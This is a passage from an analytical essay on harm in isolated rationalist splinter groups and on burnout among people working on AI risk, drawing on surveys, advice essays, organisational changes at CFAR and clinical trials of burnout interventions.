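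The group also adopted the community's approach to moral conclusions. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. They also admire "agency", which means pursuing your goals even if you have to do unusual things or break rules. Someone with both habits who becomes convinced of an absolute duty has little reason to stop at what other people consider normal. Brennan thinks these habits can be valuable, and credits them for rationalists' early warnings about COVID-19 and AI. They become much more dangerous when the belief being acted on is wrong.

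LaSota and her friends held many beliefs that weren't standard among rationalists. They were strict vegans who expected AI to take control of the Earth, and they thought people should set it an example by treating animals well. LaSota believed that trans women had special intellectual and moral gifts. The group also practised a kind of meditation meant to put one half of the brain to sleep while the other stayed awake, which Brennan suspects made it harder for them to think clearly.

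If the prosecutors are right, the group also abandoned the moral limits that Yudkowsky had written about. Brennan wants rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", or things, such as murder, that you shouldn't do even if you have a really good argument for them.

### Was the problem in the splinter groups or at the centre?

In a 2021 comment, Aella wrote that, in her experience, things usually got weird when a strong leader and an isolated subgroup developed new norms. Taylor rejected this explanation because she had seen secrecy, debugging and breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR, which were among the most established rationalist organizations.

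| Group | Leader | Isolation | Serious harm reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benton House | None mentioned | Residents found outside jobs | None mentioned |
| MIRI and CFAR | Many staff deferred to Yudkowsky or Salamon | Partial, with secret research at MIRI | Breakdowns, and some forced debugging at CFAR |
| Leverage | Anders, though interviewees said no single person was to blame | Strong | Panic attacks, terror and lasting trauma |
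| Black Lotus | One man with great influence | Strong, partly deliberate | Alleged sexual abuse, and pressure to take drugs |
| Zizians | LaSota, according to the authorities | Very strong | Four alleged killings |

Aella's explanation predicts fairly well how bad things got. The most isolated groups did the most harm, and Brennan agrees that CFAR never got as bad as Leverage. CFAR mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

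Her explanation is weaker on leadership. Leverage's interviewees described abuse that spread among ordinary members, so that a trainer who broke somebody down in a six-hour session might then lie awake with panic attacks of her own. And deference to leaders wasn't confined to splinter groups. Taylor remembers Salamon objecting that Michael Vassar was making a MIRI employee "downvote Eliezer in his head". She understood Salamon to mean that the community would struggle to get things done if it didn't agree on its leaders. (Salamon later said that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was only ever lowering people's opinions.)

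Taylor was right that the splinter groups got their ideas and contacts from the centre. Their members had read the same essays and knew many of the same people. But she had less evidence that the centre was just as dangerous.

She also noticed a reason outsiders might judge CFAR too gently. It was clear who belonged to Leverage, so anything that happened to its members counted against it. CFAR invited different people to different events, and its staff had many of their conversations with people who didn't work there. When one of those people broke down, it was much less clear whether CFAR was responsible.

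### Is "cult" a useful word?

Brennan writes about "dysfunctional" groups to avoid arguing over what counts as a cult. Many sociologists of religion also avoid the word and use "new religious movements" instead, because calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has looked at it. In the 1970s, when many people believed that the Unification Church brainwashed its recruits, the sociologist Eileen Barker studied its members in Britain. She found that about nine in ten people who went to its residential workshops never joined, and that most of those who did left within about two years.

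A group can also demand a lot of its members without harming them. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict churches can thrive because their rules keep out half-hearted members, so the people who stay get more from one another. This fits Benton House quite well. But strictness may also be dangerous, because the people most likely to object may be the first to leave.

Secular groups can also become destructive. The sociologist Janja Lalich spent about a decade in the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist group in San Francisco, and later compared it with Heaven's Gate, a religious group. Both had a charismatic leader, a promise of personal transformation and members who kept each other in line. In her account, members made choices that were reasonable by the group's standards, but they had lost sight of any others. Taylor made a similar point to Brennan, saying that rationalists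 "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

Brennan disagrees with the many academics who treat a group's doctrines mostly as excuses for control that comes from threats, exhaustion or isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs had been the main problem. The interviewees may be right, but people who joined a group for its ideas may overestimate how much those ideas mattered. Isolation and belief are also hard to separate, because people check whether a belief is reasonable by asking whoever is around.

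Taylor disliked the word "cult" because ordinary companies harm people too, and pointed out that people commonly call start-ups cults. Like Leverage, a start-up may have a visionary founder, long hours and a mission to change the world. But someone who quits a start-up usually keeps their home, their friends and their therapist. Asking what a person would lose by leaving is more useful than asking whether they are in a cult, and it leads to Brennan's advice to keep work, housing and therapy separate.

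### What a few notorious groups can tell us about everyone else

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and that their dysfunction is just more interesting. Abuse and even murder happen everywhere, but a murder with an unusual philosophy behind it gets far more attention.

A rough calculation gives this some support. At the American homicide rate of about 6 per 100,000 people a year, a community of 3,000 would have about two killings in ten years, compared with the four that prosecutors blame on the Zizians. Most rationalists are educated professionals, who probably kill much less often than average, so four is still a lot. But all four cases involve a single group with nine publicly identified members (seven defendants and two who died), so they are almost no evidence about the rest of the community.

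The objection is weaker for less visible harm. Nobody has surveyed ordinary group houses about how many people felt trapped or frightened in them, and such cases rarely make the news. Nor has anyone listed the isolated groups with forceful leaders that turned out fine, which would be the best test of Aella's explanation. Brennan knows of some strange groups that seem to have done no harm, but does not name them, to protect their privacy.

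## How common is burnout in this work, and what reduces it?

Some surveys cover people who work on AI risk and similar problems. The most recent figures come from Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org. His team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and EA community building. He discussed the results in June 2026 with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems.

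In the survey, 59% reported some burnout. More had trouble switching off from work (68%) and imposter syndrome, the fear that you aren't good enough for your job (60%). Guilt affected 56% and anxiety 54%. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that 32% were lonely or isolated and 22% were troubled by fear of death. The median person picked six problems from the list. About half said these problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

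One respondent wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives", because the need in the world is effectively unlimited.

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. With 80 answers, chance could move the burnout figure about 11 percentage points either way. Who chose to answer probably matters more. People who were struggling may have been more likely to take part, while people who had burned out and quit would be hard to reach. The percentages also combine several fields, so they don't give a rate for AI safety staff.

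Greenberg pointed out that "burnout" can mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function. He found very few respondents had a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest.

### Is it worse than other jobs?

Burnout rates depend heavily on how researchers define burnout. In *Prevalence of Burnout Among Physicians* (2018), Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues reviewed 182 studies of doctors and found at least 142 definitions of burnout or its components, with estimates of overall burnout ranging from 0 to 80.5%. Comparing Greenberg's 59% with a figure for doctors would therefore mean very little.

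Loosely worded survey questions also produce high rates in ordinary workplaces. Mind Share Partners' *New Poll Shows High Rates of Employee Burnout* reports that 90% of American employees had some level of mental health challenge in 2025. *Graduate Student and Faculty Mental Health* (Macchi, Sievert and colleagues, 2025) used clinical questionnaires, which are stricter, at 14 European economics departments in the autumn of 2021.

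| Group | Question or measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg's respondents, 60 to 110 people | Had considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological challenges | 45% |
| Postdoctoral researchers, 7,600 people in a survey by the journal *Nature* | Had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to work | 51% |
| Economics graduate students (Macchi and colleagues) | Moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety | 34.7% |
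| Economics faculty (Macchi and colleagues) | The same | 15.8% |
| Full-time US employees, 1,153 people (Mind Share Partners) | Any level of mental health challenge | 90% |

The postdocs and Greenberg's respondents answered fairly similar questions, and the postdocs look slightly worse off, even though Greenberg's question also counted people who had only thought of cutting back. If very few of his respondents had clinical disorders, they may also be healthier than the economics students. But "very few" is imprecise, and the questionnaires and cut-offs may differ.

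So working on human extinction may be no harder on people than other insecure research careers. Among the economists, 9.6% of tenured faculty had moderate to severe symptoms, compared with 31.4% of those still seeking tenure and 42.9% of those in jobs that don't lead to it. Tenured people are also older and have passed through a long selection process, so job security doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, much of AI safety is at least as insecure as a postdoc. Many newcomers go through fellowships that last a few months and then have to apply for something else. MATS, one of the main research fellowships, has recently accepted 4 to 7% of applicants. When it followed up with 18 fellows five months after their extensions had ended, about 17% were unemployed.

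Surveys of effective altruists give a more cheerful picture. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, report that most people in the 2022 EA Survey, the largest and most representative source, said EA had been neutral or good for their mental health. The three work on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, so they have an interest in the answer, but they acknowledge that people who leave EA because of bad experiences are less likely to fill in its survey, and that the 2022 survey may be too old to reflect later worries about AI. They also knew of no comparison between effective altruists and similar people outside the movement.

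Three other surveys covered mental health in more detail but were not designed to represent all of EA. The 303 respondents to the first, published in 2019, had worked 16,737 hours in the previous two weeks and lost another 1,758 to mental illness. That is nearly a tenth of their potential working time, but people with mental health problems had more reason to respond. The 2021 survey collected 352 responses about which conditions people had and how easily they could get care. The 2023 survey was for anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity.

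There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of burnout among LessWrong readers or AI safety staff. A 2020 survey of Scott Alexander's readers included 993 effective altruists, but its questions were about diagnosed and suspected mental illnesses, which aren't the same as burnout.

### Advice to individuals

In 2015 Nate Soares began an essay series called *Replacing Guilt*. He had noticed that many effective altruists were motivated by guilt. Some wasted an evening on television and used the shame to force themselves to work the next day, while others felt guilty whenever they stopped working before they were exhausted. Soares wanted to replace guilt as a motive with caring about the goal itself.

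One of his methods is to stop treating "should" as a reason. Someone who is ill and thinks "I should pick up my medication" has made the errand a test of character, and will either go resentfully or stay home and feel they have failed. If they think instead that the medicine would make them feel better at work today, they can weigh that against the trouble of going out, without either choice making them a bad person.

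Some people told Soares that guilt keeps them from doing horrible things. He replied that without guilt they'd still have their reasons for behaving well. Others said guilt teaches them not to repeat mistakes, but Soares said that people who keep feeling guilty about the same mistake aren't learning from it and need a different tool.

In practice, removing guilt can leave people without a motive to work. Three readers told Soares he had broken their motivation. One of them cared less about their work, and another could no longer make themselves do it. Soares thought this was partly what he'd intended, and went on to write about what could replace guilt. Greenberg borrows a distinction between "dirty fuel", such as beating yourself up, and "clean fuel", such as curiosity or working with a friend. He accepts that dirty fuel often works, though it does a lot of psychological harm, and more cautiously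 suggests trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks first.

Soares rejects the blame in Harry's speech but keeps the emphasis on results, writing in *Replacing Guilt* that "we will be measured only by what actually happens." That may relieve someone who has been punishing themselves for resting, but it's less comforting to someone who expects the world to end. Soares also led MIRI during the period that Jessica Taylor described, and his extensive writing against guilt evidently wasn't enough to protect her from it.

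"Pain is not the unit of Effort", a 2020 LessWrong essay by the user alkjash, argues that people who mistakenly judge how hard they're trying by how much it hurts will discount pleasant work, even if it achieves more. As antidotes, the essay proposes that if it hurts, you're probably doing it wrong, and that if you aren't happy, you aren't trying your best.

Readers mostly objected to the antidotes. One pointed out that elite athletes put themselves through a lot of pain. alkjash answered that most athletes aren't elite and that an amateur in pain usually is doing something wrong, but conceded that the antidotes were less well supported than the main claim and were partly meant to jolt people out of a harmful habit. Another reader thought LessWrong shouldn't present useful beliefs as if they were true, and suggested turning the antidotes into questions to ask yourself. Someone else had never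 heard adults praise pain. This surprised alkjash, who had mostly known Asian-American graduates of top universities.

A reader who understood the theory admitted to suffering visibly at work so that nobody would think they were cheating their employer. The reader wrote that if your boss measures effort in pain, that is at least how your boss will evaluate you. An essay can do little to change how a boss evaluates employees.

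The LessWrong post *If you are too stressed, walk away from the front lines* advises people against becoming alignment researchers out of fear. Other useful things to do include raising money, talking to politicians, cooking pasta for a researcher, or sitting alone and thinking. This is sensible advice for someone who spends their evenings anxiously reading about AI, and it's similar to Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's case for sidekicks.

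The post still divides people into heroes and helpers, and says the helpers are just as responsible for the universe as everyone else. One commenter wanted to drop the dramatic framing altogether, writing that someone who notices the danger and does something about it is about as heroic as someone who falls into the water and starts swimming.

Leaving is also harder for people who gave something up to enter this work. One effective altruist left a career working with children and was miserable for years in the new one. They had always planned to go back if things went badly, but by then they were less able to do their old job, and the family support they had counted on wasn't available.

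### What organizations have changed

CFAR has written more openly than most about what it did wrong. In a fundraising post for CFAR at the end of 2025, Anna Salamon says that many staff worked more than 60 hours a week between 2012 and 2020 and had distorted relationships with others in the community. She says she was scared about AI all the time. At workshops she took most interest in guests who might do good safety research, give money or spread the community's ideas, and was too tired to care much about what else they could offer. She also thinks that she and some colleagues were trying to do something *to* their guests, many of whom had come expecting it.

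CFAR began a pilot programme in November 2025 with its first main workshop since 2022. All the instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier and makes it easier to discuss closing CFAR, because nobody depends on it for their whole income or sense of purpose. CFAR no longer asks staff or guests to sacrifice their well-being on the chance that this will help with AI. Salamon plans to shut CFAR down if it can't cover its costs on these terms.

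This promise matters more because it involves money. Salamon could have sincerely decided to care more about her guests while her donors were still paying mainly for AI safety recruits. No longer asking donors to fund recruitment removes one reason to treat guests as recruits, though it may also leave CFAR short of money.

CFAR has new precautions for guests too. It advises people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first, because intense retreats may trigger episodes in vulnerable people. It also asks guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs.

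Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who left in 2019, was not reassured and commented that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He alleged that some staff had pursued their own agendas at guests' expense, often without telling them, and that some of the same people were still involved. He thought this hadn't been a problem for at least 95% of participants. But he didn't trust people who had repeatedly caused harm to recognize when they had stopped, and he put little weight on their reports that they had changed.

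Sabien declined to give details when readers asked, so it's hard to judge how serious the incidents were. His general complaint is close to what Salamon admits about the old workshops. Her evidence that things have improved is mostly that the instructors felt relaxed, people seemed friendlier and guests loved an exercise in which they took turns as hero and sidekick. Those are good signs, but guests who had a bad time may be the least likely to tell the people who ran the workshop.

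Salamon's attitude to such criticism probably matters as much as the new rules. She used to panic when people publicly doubted CFAR, because she feared staff would become discouraged, but in the fundraising post she tells potential donors about Sabien's warning.

Elsewhere in AI safety, a fair amount of help is available, but there is little evidence about how well it works. An online directory lists about 80 therapists and coaches who work with effective altruists. A shortage of coaches may not be the main problem, since one coach had received only about a dozen enquiries from the community in nearly five years, apart from those at conferences. Rethink Wellbeing runs free groups in which peers guide one another through cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The organization says earlier participants may have gained four to eight productive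 hours a week. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people often seek help when they are at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway.

Many fellowships now employ community health managers, but they often only have time to react to problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a team that people can approach about problems in the community. There seems to be no public count of how many AI safety organizations offer burnout leave or a way to complain to someone outside management.

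Peer support among AI researchers risks creating a situation like the one at Leverage, where colleagues and bosses also acted as therapists. Outside therapists avoid this, but people doing secret research may not be able to tell a therapist what frightens them. One person from another safety-critical industry described a useful compromise, in which people with the same job at different companies met regularly to work on shared technical problems. Nobody intended the meetings as emotional support, but they made that person feel less alone with the problem.

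### What works in trials

Most good trials of burnout treatments have involved doctors and other health workers. In *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (2017), Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 20 comparisons involving 1,550 doctors. On average, the treatments lowered burnout by 0.29 of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. A typical doctor who got the treatment would be less burnt out than about 61% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

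Changes to the organization, such as lighter workloads or different shifts, reduced burnout more (effect size 0.45) than treatments aimed at the doctors, such as mindfulness training (0.18). This is the best direct evidence for fixing the job first. But the two approaches were tested in separate trials at different hospitals, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap.

Other reviews are more favorable to individual treatment. Sietske Tamminga and colleagues reviewed 117 trials in *Individual-level interventions for reducing occupational stress in healthcare workers* (2023). Over the first few months, techniques that addressed stressful thoughts and feelings reduced stress by about 0.37 of a standard deviation, and techniques that took people's minds off them, such as relaxation or exercise, reduced it by about 0.55. These trials measured stress, which is easier to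 change quickly than burnout. *Interventions to prevent and reduce physician burnout* (2016), by Colin West and colleagues, found that both individual and organizational approaches helped. Across the studies that measured it, overall burnout fell from 54% to 44%.

Coaching also reduced emotional exhaustion in at least one trial. In *Effect of a Professional Coaching Intervention on the Well-being and Distress of Physicians* (2019), Liselotte Dyrbye and colleagues randomly assigned 88 doctors to six sessions of professional coaching over five months or to a waiting list. The share with high emotional exhaustion fell by 19.5 percentage points among the coached doctors and rose by 9.8 points among those who waited. Coaching didn't clearly improve their job satisfaction or make them feel less detached from patients. The coaches were outside professionals, unlike the trainers at Leverage.

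Ordinary workplace wellness schemes may do much less. William Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024) compared 46,336 British workers and found that those who had used mindfulness classes, resilience training or well-being apps were no better off than colleagues who hadn't. The data came from a single point in time, so the schemes may have helped people who were worse off to begin with. Still, employers shouldn't assume that giving everyone an app solves the problem.

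*A Cluster Randomized Trial of Interventions to Improve Work Conditions and Clinician Burnout in Primary Care* (2015), by Mark Linzer and colleagues, tested changes to the work itself at 34 American clinics. Some clinics reorganized their workflow, improved communication or fixed problems that staff had complained about. Burnout fell for 21.8% of clinicians at those clinics and 7.1% at the others.

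None of these trials involved people who thought their work might decide whether humanity survives, but AI safety organizations could still offer longer contracts, assign tasks that can be finished, and keep managers out of their staff's therapy. Some people in the field also complain of senior colleagues who are excellent in a crisis but otherwise unclear about what they want from junior staff. Without clear expectations, employees can't tell when they have done enough, whether or not they worry about extinction.

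This evidence supports changing the job first and offering coaching or therapy as well. People who are already ill need treatment whatever their employer does.

### Resting in order to work

Much of the community's advice defends rest as a way of getting more done. Greenberg compares people who want to save the world to Olympic athletes, who avoid training at full intensity every day because they would get injured. The post on leaving the front lines says more bluntly that readers should look after their minds because "we have no use for a broken tool."

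The objection is that this keeps the original pressure in place, as it did for the memoirist who tried to use films and friends to restore their energy for work. People who recover slowly will feel that their recovery isn't worth the effort, and those who can never do the work again will have no reason to look after themselves.

The productivity argument still has some merit. It's often true, and a person who cares only about impact may not listen to any other. It might persuade them to see a doctor. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said that accepting her human limits was a helpful first step but wasn't enough to let her rest without guilt. She had also noticed that part of her wanted to work hard so that people would admire her, and an argument about impact doesn't address that.

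Greenberg goes further than the athlete comparison. He thinks people value several things for their own sake, including relationships, pleasure, truth and reducing suffering, and that pretending otherwise doesn't make the other values go away. When these values conflict, he suggests choosing between them deliberately and acknowledging that the one not chosen also mattered. But he also warns that neglecting them leads to burnout, so even this argument could be read as advice about productivity. Wise and colleagues say that well-being has intrinsic value because "we're all sentient beings who matter", and only then add that a community in poor mental health is unlikely to do much good.

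Wise and her colleagues would tell someone to rest even if resting wouldn't improve that person's work at all. The broken-tool argument wouldn't apply in that case.

Employers can also set a fixed end to the working day, such as six o'clock, and have managers go home then too. Employees then don't have to prove each evening that leaving is good for the world.
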